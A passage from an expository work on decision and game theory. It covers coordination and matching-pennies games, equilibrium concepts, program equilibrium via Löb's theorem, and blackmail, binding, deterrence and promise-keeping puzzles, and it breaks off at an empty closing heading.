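The predictors in the last section had already made their forecasts, so only one agent in each case still had a choice to make. Often, though, two agents are choosing, and each is trying to predict the other. Game theorists call this a game. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that games need no new decision theory. If the players choose separately, neither can influence the other's act. Each player can therefore treat the other's possible acts as the dependency hypotheses, and needs only a credence in each of them. The U formula doesn't determine what those credences should be, so game theorists rely on assumptions about the other player to set them.

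### A coordination game

Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. If both choose High, each receives 10. If both choose Low, each receives 1. Otherwise they receive nothing. Let h be a player's credence that the other will choose High. Then:

U(High) = 10h

U(Low) = 1 − h

Low has a higher U than High whenever h is below 1/11. The core rule therefore lets two players choose Low because each expects the other to, although they would be ten times better off if both chose High.

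An evidential decision theorist avoids this trap against a twin. If the twins choose alike 99% of the time, V is 9.9 for High and 0.99 for Low, whatever the player expected at the start. A causal decision theorist might start out 5% confident that it will choose High. Its probability h that the twin chooses High is then 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059, which gives High a U of 0.59 and Low a U of 0.941. Deliberation makes it more confident that it will choose Low, and Low still has the higher U once it is certain. Requiring stable beliefs or a ratifiable act therefore doesn't exclude Low.

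Some of the stronger rules favor High against a twin. Gallow's graded comparison scores High at 9.89 and Low at 0.89, Weirich's rule keeps both acts and then picks the one with the higher V, and Arntzenius wants the agent to be in the best equilibrium. But these rules recommend High only because the player's choice is evidence about the twin's. Against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to the player's, h doesn't change when the player learns its own choice, so a player who starts with a low h should still choose Low.

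It is surprisingly hard to give the player a reason to expect High. The textbook discusses a similar game, in which two friends hope to end up at the same party. Suppose a player with no other evidence sets h at one half and therefore chooses High. The other player has the same evidence and should reason the same way, so it will choose High too, and one half was the wrong credence. But the evidence doesn't rule out a player who expects Low because it thinks that the other expects Low, and so on, so it doesn't follow that h should be 1. These beliefs are coherent, even if it is unclear how anybody could reasonably arrive at them.

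### What the players know about each other

The weakest of the standard assumptions is common knowledge of the payoffs and of both players' rationality. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In this example from the textbook, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
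| R1 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| R2 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| R3 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |

R2 is better for Row than R3 whatever Column does, so Column can rule out R3, the only act that would make C3 Column's best choice. C2 is then Column's best act, whether Row chooses R1 or R2. Row can predict this, and so chooses R1. To make that prediction, Row has to know that Column knows Row's payoffs and that Column knows Row won't choose a dominated act.

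In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently identified the acts that can survive such reasoning, and called them rationalizable. A rationalizable act is best given some belief about what the other player will do, and that belief allows only acts that are themselves best given some belief, and so on without end. Common knowledge of payoffs and rationality guarantees only that both players choose rationalizable acts. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, only the selfish act is rationalizable. In the coordination game, both High and Low are, so one player can confidently choose High while the other confidently chooses Low.

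The next assumption is a common prior, which means that the players would assign the same probabilities to every combination of acts if neither had any private information. Robert Aumann proved in 1987 that with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, those probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium*. The easiest way to picture one is with a mediator. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses a game from Aumann in which each player can yield or insist:

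| | Other yields | Other insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Insist | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator draws one of three combinations: both yield (probability one half), only the first player insists (one quarter), or only the second does (one quarter). It tells each player only their own part. A player told to yield thinks there is a two-thirds chance the other was too. Yielding is then worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and insisting is worth 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0, which is also 14/3, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. A player told to insist knows the other will yield, and prefers 7 to 6. Both can therefore follow the mediator, and each receives 5.25 on average.

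This is the ratifiability test from the last section, applied to every act a player might be told to do, with the other player's acts as the dependency hypotheses. Skyrms points out that Aumann used the notion without naming it and without contact with the philosophers who had been debating it. Any private information that leads a player to its choice can replace the mediator's instruction. Skyrms also shows that if the players have different priors, each still expects to do an act that is ratifiable given its own beliefs, but no single set of probabilities represents both players' beliefs.

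In the coordination game, a player who chooses Low must be at least 10/11 confident that the other will too, and one who chooses High must be at least 1/11 confident that the other will choose High. A common prior therefore limits the chance of a mismatch to at most 20/121, or about 17%, but both players may still be certain to choose Low.

Finally, suppose that the players' choices are also probabilistically independent. Learning what it will do then tells a player nothing about the other, and the correlated equilibrium becomes a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's act is best given what the other does. Another route, which Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved in 1995, does not start from a common prior. If two players know the payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know each other's beliefs about what they will do, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. The reason is simple: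 if Column knows what Row believes and knows that Row is rational, Column can expect only acts that are best given Row's beliefs. (With three or more players, the theorem needs a common prior and common knowledge of the beliefs.)

The coordination game has three Nash equilibria: both players choose High, both choose Low, or each chooses High with probability 1/11. So even after all these additions, Low is still permissible. The assumptions are also demanding, because reasonable people often start from different opinions and players can rarely read each other's beliefs. The textbook suggests that players might learn these beliefs by replicating each other's reasoning, or by having played the game before. A minimalist can accept such knowledge where it exists, but has no reason to build it into decision theory, because the U formula also covers players who face someone irrational or someone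 they know little about.

### Beliefs that change with the act

Spohn's alternative gives up independence more thoroughly than Aumann did. Write K for the other player's act, A for an act that the player might do, and B for any alternative. The three kinds of equilibrium impose these conditions on every A with a positive probability:

Nash: Σ P(K) × v(A & K) ≥ Σ P(K) × v(B & K)

Correlated: Σ P(K given A) × v(A & K) ≥ Σ P(K given A) × v(B & K)

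Dependency: Σ P(K given A) × v(A & K) ≥ Σ P(K given B) × v(B & K)

In a correlated equilibrium, a player who is going to do A keeps the beliefs that go with A when it considers B. In a dependency equilibrium, it switches to the beliefs that go with B. The condition for a dependency equilibrium is therefore that V(A) is at least V(B).

This allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Let c be the probability that the other cooperates given that the player does, and d the probability that the other cooperates given that the player defects. Then V is 2c for cooperating and 1 + 2d for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good if c exceeds d by at least one half. In a correlated equilibrium, the player would use the same probability, c, to evaluate both acts, and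 defecting would be better by 1.

If both players are certain to cooperate, probabilities conditional on defection are undefined. Spohn deals with this by treating certainty as a limit. Suppose the players almost certainly both cooperate, and otherwise both defect. Cooperating has a V of 2 and defecting a V of 1, however small the chance of defection. As that chance shrinks to zero, the players approach certain cooperation, which therefore counts as a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proves more generally that any pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. In the yielding game, it is therefore a dependency equilibrium for both players to yield for certain and receive 6 each.

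The condition also admits some bad outcomes. In the coordination game, suppose both players are certain they will end up with either High-Low or Low-High, each equally likely. Each act then has a V of zero, so neither player sees a reason to switch, and both get nothing. Under the condition for a correlated equilibrium, a player who was about to choose Low would notice that the other was about to choose High, and would switch. So dependency equilibrium by itself does not explain why players should end up with the helpful correlations. Spohn proposes looking at the equilibria that are best for both players, but that requires a further step.

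Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like causal nonsense, as if each player's act influenced the other's, but he replies that a correlation can also come from a common cause. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper of the same main title by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of the original prisoners, who could form "entangled" beliefs during a long criminal career together before the police separated them. A causal decision theorist might object that treating an act as an intervention cuts it off from its causes, including any common cause. Spohn and colleagues answer that game theory itself explains players' acts by their beliefs and desires, which can influence one another long before the players choose.

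I think this answer shows that entangled beliefs can be reasonable, but not that players should choose by V. Lewis already accepted that twins would almost certainly choose alike, and still thought each should take the thousand. Spohn says the players are free to break the entanglement, in which case they defect. A causal decision theorist will ask why a player would keep it, when breaking it gains her 1 whatever the other player does.

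*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) makes the bolder assumption that if a player had chosen differently, the other would have predicted that choice. Fourny builds on Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, in which ideal reasoners in symmetrical positions must reach the same answer, so each should pick the act that is best if everyone picks it. He extends this to asymmetrical games without tied payoffs by repeatedly eliminating outcomes that give a player less than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, which eliminates the outcomes in which one player gets 0. Only matching choices remain, so cooperating now guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection. At most one outcome survives, and when one does, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Fourny notes that the players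 only need to believe that they predict each other perfectly.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, explains why a causal decision theorist would reject that conditional. Suppose a man who is slow but reliable at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by ticking the correct total on a list. He can reasonably think, "If I'm going to tick $130, then $130 is the right answer," but he can't conclude that ticking $130 would get him $130. Similarly, a player who trusts the other's forecast can think, "If I am going to do A, the other expects A." It doesn't follow that if she *were* to do A, the other would have expected it. Gibbard allows the first conditional in an argument that rules an act out, by showing that if A were rational, the other would expect it, and A would then not be the best act. But only the second conditional could be a reason for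 choosing A. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, a player who relied on the second conditional would drive straight on because the other would foresee this and swerve. If both drivers reasoned this way, they would crash. Players do sometimes race to bind themselves first, but a driver gains nothing by merely reasoning as if she had already done so.

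### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 if the coins match, and the other player wins it if they differ. Suppose both are good predictors and each plays the best reply to their forecast. Each player then wins exactly when their forecast is correct. Since exactly one of them wins each round, their success rates add up to 100%, so they can't both be 90% reliable.

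Gibbard makes the same point with ampeh, a game that girls play in Ghana. Two girls each jump onto one foot, and one tries to match the other's choice of foot while the other tries to avoid a match. Gibbard imagines the players as two robots that can read each other's programs. If each could work out in time what the other would do, both would succeed, which is impossible. So at least one must fail to predict the other, even with full information about how it works. Borrowing an argument from Lewis and Jane Richardson, Gibbard concludes that there is no ideally powerful algorithm, because for any algorithm there could be a more powerful one.

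If only one player can predict, the other faces a version of Death in Damascus in which travel is free. Neither heads nor tails is ratifiable for that player. Game theorists recommend a mixed strategy, in which a chance device chooses between the acts with fixed probabilities. A fair coin gives the matcher an even chance of winning whatever the other player does. If he chose heads with a probability of 60% and his opponent foresaw this, she would show tails and he would win only 40% of the time.

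In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) argues that mixed acts, such as tossing a coin to choose, are often the only appropriate ratifiable acts. In matching pennies, on the supposition that the matcher tosses a fair coin, his opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails, so heads, tails and the toss each give him a one-half chance of winning. Since no alternative is better than tossing, the toss is ratifiable. Harper thinks that needing mixtures is no more a defect in ratifiability than it is in game theory. He also suggests that an agent stuck at a deliberational equilibrium, with one-half credence in each act, may not need a coin because it has turned itself into a chance device.

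Allowing mixtures also avoids some of the worst recommendations of ratifiability. Without them, F was the only ratifiable act in the shell game, though it paid just $1. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between G and H can expect $9.50, and the toss is ratifiable if the predictor is then equally likely to have forecast G or H.

Harper discusses another case, which Reed Richter had used against causal decision theory. Two partners who tend to choose alike each pick act 1 or act 2. They receive 10 each if both pick act 1 and 100 each if they differ, but lose 1,000 each if both pick act 2. Richter thought a player should obviously pick act 1. Causal decision theory can't endorse that choice, because a player sure of picking act 1 expects the partner to pick it too, and would then do better by switching to act 2. Harper replies that the player should use a chance device that picks act 1 with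 a probability of about 0.924. If the partner does the same with an independent device, the average payoff is 16.8, compared with 10 if both simply pick act 1. An evidential decision theorist who could randomize would choose the same mixture, since it has the highest V. So the case no longer favors evidential decision theory once both partners have independent chance devices.

Gibbard questions why a player should stick to the mixture. Once the matcher has decided to toss the coin, every alternative, including showing heads, has the same U as tossing. Gibbard therefore calls the mixture *weakly* self-ratifying. If the matcher instead settled on heads and expected his opponent to have foreseen it, he would no longer think heads was best. Gibbard still finds it strange that a theory should require this one mixture when a player who has decided on it sees nothing wrong with the alternatives.

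He suggests giving up the assumption that rationality determines exactly what a player will do. If rationality permits both heads and tails, the opponent may know everything about the player's situation and still not know which he will show. The one-half then describes the *opponent's* credence, and the player can just show heads. Joyce attributes a similar reading to Aumann and adapts it to decisions like Murder Lesion, though he concedes one obvious problem: these decisions have no other player to hold the credence. Gibbard describes a decision of the same kind, in which smoking is dangerous only to people with a gene that also makes them reckless enough to smoke. He concludes that the trouble arises because one's act is evidence about something it can't affect, not because one's opponent is rational.

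Harper's solution also assumes that Death can foresee which mixture a man will choose, but not how the device will come out. Skyrms warns against taking this for granted. If the opponent in Matching Pennies can foresee how the toss will land, a matcher who tosses always loses, while showing heads without tossing would have given him an even chance. The toss is then no more ratifiable than heads or tails. Any fee for tossing, however small, also makes the toss unratifiable. On the supposition that the matcher tosses, the opponent is equally likely to show heads or tails, so the matcher would have done better to show heads and save the fee.

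Joyce adds that a player may be able to renege once the device has given its result. He also shows that mixtures do not help in Murder Lesion. If Mary lets a device decide whether she shoots, her choice gives her no evidence about whether she has the lesion. Shooting outright therefore keeps its initial U of 4, while a device that shoots with probability p has a U of only 4p, so no such mixture is ratifiable. Randomizing is useful in many games, but it does not always give a causal decision theorist a ratifiable act.

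### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can read each other's code, which brings mutual prediction much closer to the ideal cases. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes causal decision theory agents that can consult an oracle about how other programs will behave, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask whether it will probably output 1 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering that question at random. In games, these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and the oracle's random answers supply the mixed strategies. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads half the time.

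For every Nash equilibrium, there is an oracle that leads the agents to play it, so an oracle could leave both agents choosing Low in the coordination game. The agents would also defect against exact copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent evaluates an act by imagining its own output replaced and every other program unchanged, even one with the same code.

Other programs can do better. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied one that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program. But this is fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a sturdier program, FairBot, which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent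 will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got this wrong at first. Each copy seems to need the other to cooperate first, so one would expect both searches to end without a proof and both copies to defect.

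The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". From FairBot's code, one can prove that *if* p has a short enough proof, then p is true, because FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if p is provable, then p", it can prove p itself. In outline, leaving the lengths of proofs aside, the argument goes as follows:

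1. Construct a statement S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then p".
2. Suppose that S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with what S says, it can prove p.
3. If p is provable, FairBot cooperates, so p is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together prove "if S is provable, then p". But that is equivalent to S, so S has been proved.
5. S is therefore provable, and p follows.

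Critch showed that this still works when the programs can only search for proofs up to a limited length. He also proved that two *different* programs will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, provided their limits are large enough. If the proof system never proves anything false, neither program can be exploited, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

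If the two copies of FairBot print their answers at the same moment in separate rooms, neither answer can affect the other. On the causal counterfactual, if the second copy had printed "defect", the first would still have printed "cooperate", and the second would have received 3 instead of 2. Critch objects that this outcome is logically impossible. For the second copy to defect, its code would have to be different. There would then be no proof that it cooperates, so the first copy would have defected too.

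A causal decision theorist can answer that the counterfactual describes an intervention, such as a printer fault, rather than a program that contradicts its own code. The first copy has already read the code and would have cooperated whatever the printer did. This makes the counterfactual coherent, but it is debatable whether a printer fault is the right model of a program's *choice*. If the option is what the code outputs, it is available in one room only if it is also available in the other.

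She can also point out that FairBot doesn't calculate U or weigh its options, so its success doesn't show how a deliberating agent should choose. But a program that calculated U in the usual way would defect, and FairBot, finding no proof that it would cooperate, would defect too. The program would receive 1, whereas another FairBot would receive 2. A programmer who uses causal decision theory would therefore rather submit FairBot, because her code influences what the other program does.

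## Threats, promises and binding in advance

A programmer who submits FairBot binds herself before the game begins, and this works because the other program can still respond to her code. Timing also matters for threats and promises. An agent makes a threat or a promise to influence somebody now, but has to carry it out later, when the attempt has already succeeded or failed. U counts only what an act can still affect, so a causal decision theorist may wish she were known for keeping promises and ignoring threats, and still find no reason to keep this promise or ignore this threat.

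### Two kinds of blackmail

Suppose a blackmailer can predict how people will respond to a letter, and writes only to those he expects to pay. Paying costs $1,000. Refusing costs $10,000, because he has arranged for the harm to follow automatically. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version called counterfactual blackmail, in which the blackmailer is a researcher who has read the code of an AI system that trades stocks. He has written a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system wires him $100 million within a day. He is risk-averse, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

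Once the letter has arrived, U is −$1,000 for paying and −$10,000 for refusing. V is the same, because the target already knows that the blackmailer expected payment, and its choice is not evidence about anything else that matters. (V would be undefined for refusing if the forecasts were perfect, but any chance of error makes it defined.) Both theories therefore recommend paying. But the blackmailer would never have sent the letter to a known refuser. If the forecasts are 99% accurate, people who would pay lose $990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $100. Refusers do better when accuracy is above 10/11 (about 91%), which is why theorists who evaluate policies instead of acts would refuse.

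In the other kind of blackmail, the two theories disagree. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a homeowner who has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He writes if and only if she has termites or would pay, but not both. His letter explains all of this. The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logical term "exclusive or". Suppose 1% of houses have termites.

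| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would pay | Gets a letter, loses $1,000 | Gets no letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Would refuse | Gets no letter, loses nothing | Gets a letter, loses $1,000,000 |

If she has a letter and pays, she has no termites, so V(pay) is −$1,000. If she has a letter and refuses, she has termites, so V(refuse) is −$1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist pays. A causal decision theorist points out that paying the predictor doesn't kill termites. If t is her credence that she has them, then:

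U(pay) = −$1,000,000 × t − $1,000

U(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × t

She saves $1,000 by refusing, whatever t is. People who would pay lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. Termites are equally common in both groups, but people who would pay get the letter only when the house has no termites.

The difference is small here because the demand is small, but an evidential decision theorist would pay any sum below $1,000,000. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the demand is $100 million and the bad news is a scandal that has a 0.4% probability and would cost the target $150 million. Targets that would pay lose $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for those that would refuse.

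Soares and Levinstein chose this example partly because the tickle defence doesn't apply to it. However well the homeowner knows her own beliefs and desires, she can't consistently trust the letter and also think she might both pay and have termites. An evidential decision theorist can still reply, correctly, that among people holding a letter, the payers are far better off. But this comparison leaves out the people who would have paid, got no letter and had termites.

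### When each theory recommends binding

Either theory can recommend binding oneself against blackmail if the chance comes early enough. A causal decision theorist who expects to give in to the first blackmailer would gain if she bound herself to refuse before he made his forecast. Her U would rise from −$990 to −$100, so she should be willing to pay up to $890 for the binding. An evidential decision theorist has a similar reason to prepare for XOR blackmail. Before any letter could have arrived, V is −$10,000 if she binds herself to refuse and −$10,990 if she does not. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $990 to bind herself, even though she would think it correct to pay the blackmailer once a letter arrived.

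The theories differ on how early an agent must bind herself. For a causal decision theorist, binding is early enough only if it can still influence the forecast, so she would bind herself to one-box before Newcomb's predictor examines her. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) contrasts this with an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. There she would reject an offer to bind herself not to smoke, because she would give up the pleasure of smoking without making cancer less likely.

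Timing matters in the same way when a program is copied. Suppose programmers are preparing an agent for a one-round prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. If they change the code before copying it, the change affects both players, and U is higher for writing a program that cooperates. If they can change only one of the programs after copying, U is higher for making it defect, as Soares and Fallenstein note.

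If a causal decision theorist can bind herself on Monday, she will bind herself to one-box against a predictor who examines her on Tuesday, but not against one who examined her on Sunday, even if the predictors are equally accurate and offer the same boxes. She can defend the difference, since on Monday she can still influence the Tuesday predictor's forecast but not the Sunday predictor's. But her behavior can seem strange to someone who watches her choose on Wednesday, because she takes one box from the Tuesday predictor and two from the Sunday predictor, and nothing the observer can see explains why.

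An evidential decision theorist may want to bind herself to one-boxing even after the forecast. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, mentions a version in which both boxes are transparent. Once she has seen whether the million is there, her choice gives her no further news about it, so even she takes both boxes. Suppose the predictor has filled the boxes but she hasn't looked yet. If the predictor would also have foreseen her decision to bind herself, binding has the same advantage in V as one-boxing does in the original problem, so she binds herself. A causal decision theorist in the same position would refuse, because binding would cost her $1,000 and could no longer affect the contents.

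Schwarz uses "binding" in a strict sense, in which the agent turns its future self into an automaton that executes a plan. An agent that has bound itself to one-box will later take one box without deciding to. Schwarz can therefore accept that a rational agent might end up one-boxing, while denying that anyone could rationally decide to do it. He reports that Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding, because it would help in some puzzles about infinitely many choices. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to this view. Christopher Meacham objected that their claim is like saying that rational agents need a capacity to randomize. Meacham thought that was clearly false, but Schwarz has defended it too.

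A minimalist can treat binding oneself as an ability that some agents have and others lack, like a good memory. For an agent who has it, binding is one more available act, with its own U.

### Intending without being able to bind

Sometimes an agent can rely only on its intentions. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But it knows that, if attacked, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people.

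Kavka argues that it is right to form the deterrent intention, because a great deal is at stake and the nation will probably never have to act on it. If so, it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. Moral philosophers have usually assumed the opposite, and Kavka thinks this is because most intentions have important effects only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what another agent does, and if it succeeds, the intended act never takes place.

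The same conflict arises for U without any appeal to morality. Suppose that an attack reduces the nation's utility by 100 and retaliating reduces it by a further 10. If intending to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to 1%, the U of forming the intention is −1.1 and the U of not forming it is −50. After an attack, however, retaliating only increases the loss from 100 to 110.

A rational and morally good leader therefore cannot intend to retaliate, because he knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to. A leader who didn't accept those reasons as conclusive wouldn't be good, and one who accepted them but was still disposed to retaliate wouldn't be rational. He can firmly pledge to strike back, but Kavka counts this only as *trying* to form the intention. To succeed, he would have to change his own values, perhaps through a program of re-education that made him vengeful.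 Strategists had already considered handing the decision to a machine or to somebody known to want revenge, and Kavka adds the option of leaving it to the leader's own corrupted future self. Even if the re-education would probably fail, the leader could attempt it while bluffing.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) poses the problem without a threat. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning. She can keep the money whether or not she drinks the toxin.

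She can't intend to drink if she already plans to change her mind. The contract forbids her from giving herself another reason to drink, for instance by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, and from using hypnosis or deliberate forgetting. She would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars, but by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can't form the intention to drink.

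Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than commands we can give ourselves at will. A reward for *intending* to drink is no reason to *drink*, just as an offer of money for believing something isn't evidence that it is true. On this account, the woman hasn't misapplied the U formula. Forming the intention would have a very high U if she could do it, but it isn't one of her available acts.

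Derek Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem with a promise. A driver finds him dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't make him pay, but she can predict with 99% accuracy whether he will. Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000. Once he is in the city, he knows he has survived, so U and V are both $1,000 higher for keeping his money than for paying. The driver will probably predict this and leave him in the desert.

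A man who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a man who wouldn't. Under both theories, he should bind himself to pay while still in the desert if he can. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to argue against both theories, because using V instead of U gives a man no reason to pay once he knows he is safe.

### Whether a rational intention makes the act rational

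The philosopher David Gauthier thought the hitchhiker could rationally pay without being bound. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he distinguished two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act that serves her best at the time. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, which pays 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 to a lone defector and his victim. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one mistakes a straightforward maximizer for her own kind and is exploited. Otherwise both players defect. The average payoffs are:

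Constrained maximizer: 1 + r × p − (1 − r) × q

Straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2 × r × q

The constrained maximizer does better if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, for example, constrained maximizers average 1.3 and straightforward maximizers average 1.2.

So the disposition to cooperate can be worth having if people can read each other fairly well. A causal decision theorist can accept this and acquire the disposition if she knows how. But Gauthier also claimed that if it is rational to adopt a disposition or an intention, it is rational to act on it. In a 1984 paper, he applied this even to deterrence, claiming that if the nation was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it would be rational to retaliate.

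Gauthier called it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy and reject the act it requires. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) disagreed. He answered that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he could consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. He thought it unfortunate that forming the right intention may cause the retaliation, but held that retaliating would still be wrong.

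Lewis also considered a better argument for Gauthier's side. To give himself a real intention to retaliate, the leader must give himself a motive, and once he has the motive, retaliating will satisfy one of his desires. Lewis replied that this makes retaliating rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies the implanted desire at the expense of all his others. He also thought the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence his own country practiced.

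Parfit (2001) agreed with Lewis that it could be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Gauthier held that acting on a sensibly acquired disposition is always rational. This may seem plausible for trustworthiness, but Parfit pointed out that a disposition to carry out threats, or to ignore the threats of others, could also be in someone's interest. If someone who had sensibly acquired the first disposition met someone who had sensibly acquired the second, then on Gauthier's view both could be acting rationally as they destroyed each other.

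*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) defends a more limited view, in which an agent should ask whether carrying out an intention leaves it better off than if it had never formed one. The rescued hitchhiker is $1,000 poorer after paying, but without a sincere promise he would probably have died in the desert. The woman who drinks the toxin is ill, but she is a million dollars richer. Both should therefore do what they intended. A nation that retaliates after deterrence has failed is worse off than if it had never made the threat, so it should not retaliate.

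With this change, Gauthier could support promises without supporting pointless revenge. But if the nation knows in advance that it shouldn't retaliate, it can't sincerely intend to, so it loses the benefit of deterrence. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh uses Gauthier's own test, on which the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best advance people's aims if they obeyed it. MacIntosh points out that Gauthier's 1984 theory was supposed to cover both assurances and threats, while the 1994 theory covers only assurances. He finds problems with both theories and offers a replacement that he thinks does better on the test. A causal decision theorist can reject the test, because the advantages of obeying a theory depend partly on how other agents respond to people who obey it.

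Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion about promises by studying choices made in sequence. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and considers only the plans she would carry out. In the desert, she sees that she won't pay, so she looks for a way to bind herself. A *resolute* chooser plans to be rescued and then pay, and she pays because that was the plan. Unlike an automaton, she still makes a choice in the city, but she gives weight to having made the plan. The U formula gives the plan no weight unless she values keeping to her plans.

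McClennen's proposal would let an agent avoid some predictable losses without outside help. But it requires a new kind of reason, which makes a past decision count even when none of its benefits are still at stake. Following the best plan would also sometimes be a mistake. In a case from Schwarz, a door on the left leads to a box containing $7, and a door on the right leads to a room with a black box and a white box. A psychologist has worked out which of those two boxes the agent would take if it were in the room, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other.

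Suppose the agent thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box. The plan of going right and taking a particular box then has a U of $5, whichever box it is. Going left has a U of $7, so it is the best plan. But if the agent goes right and takes whichever box it is inclined to, it can expect $10. A resolute chooser who settles on the plan with the highest U therefore gets $3 less than someone who chooses one step at a time.

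### Binding against problems one may never face

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns about the predictor only after the forecast, when a causal decision theorist sees no point in binding herself to take one box. She could instead bind herself in advance, in case she ever meets such a predictor. Schwarz reports that Spohn recommended this in 2011.

Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if the agent would take *two* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. Someone who has bound herself to one-box in the original problem leaves with $1,000, while someone disposed to two-box leaves with $1,001,000.

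| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound to one-box in the original | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Disposed to two-box in the original | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If an agent is sure to face exactly one of these problems, binding in advance raises its expected winnings only if the original has a probability above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or just over 50%. Schwarz thinks we have no reason to expect one more than the other. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character, whereas demons who punish cooperative people are rare. Schwarz granted that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money, but real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, which changes the payoffs. The case for binding in advance depends on which predictors the agent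 is likely to meet, and a decision theory can't settle that.

Whether an agent should bind herself to refuse blackmail depends on a similar estimate. Suppose that some blackmailers forecast perfectly and threaten only people who will pay, while others threaten everyone and always carry out their threats against those who refuse. Payers lose $1,000 to either kind. Refusers lose nothing to the blackmailers who forecast and $10,000 to those who don't. An agent who expects to meet one blackmailer should bind herself to refuse only if the chance that he forecasts is above 90%.

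### Racing to bind first

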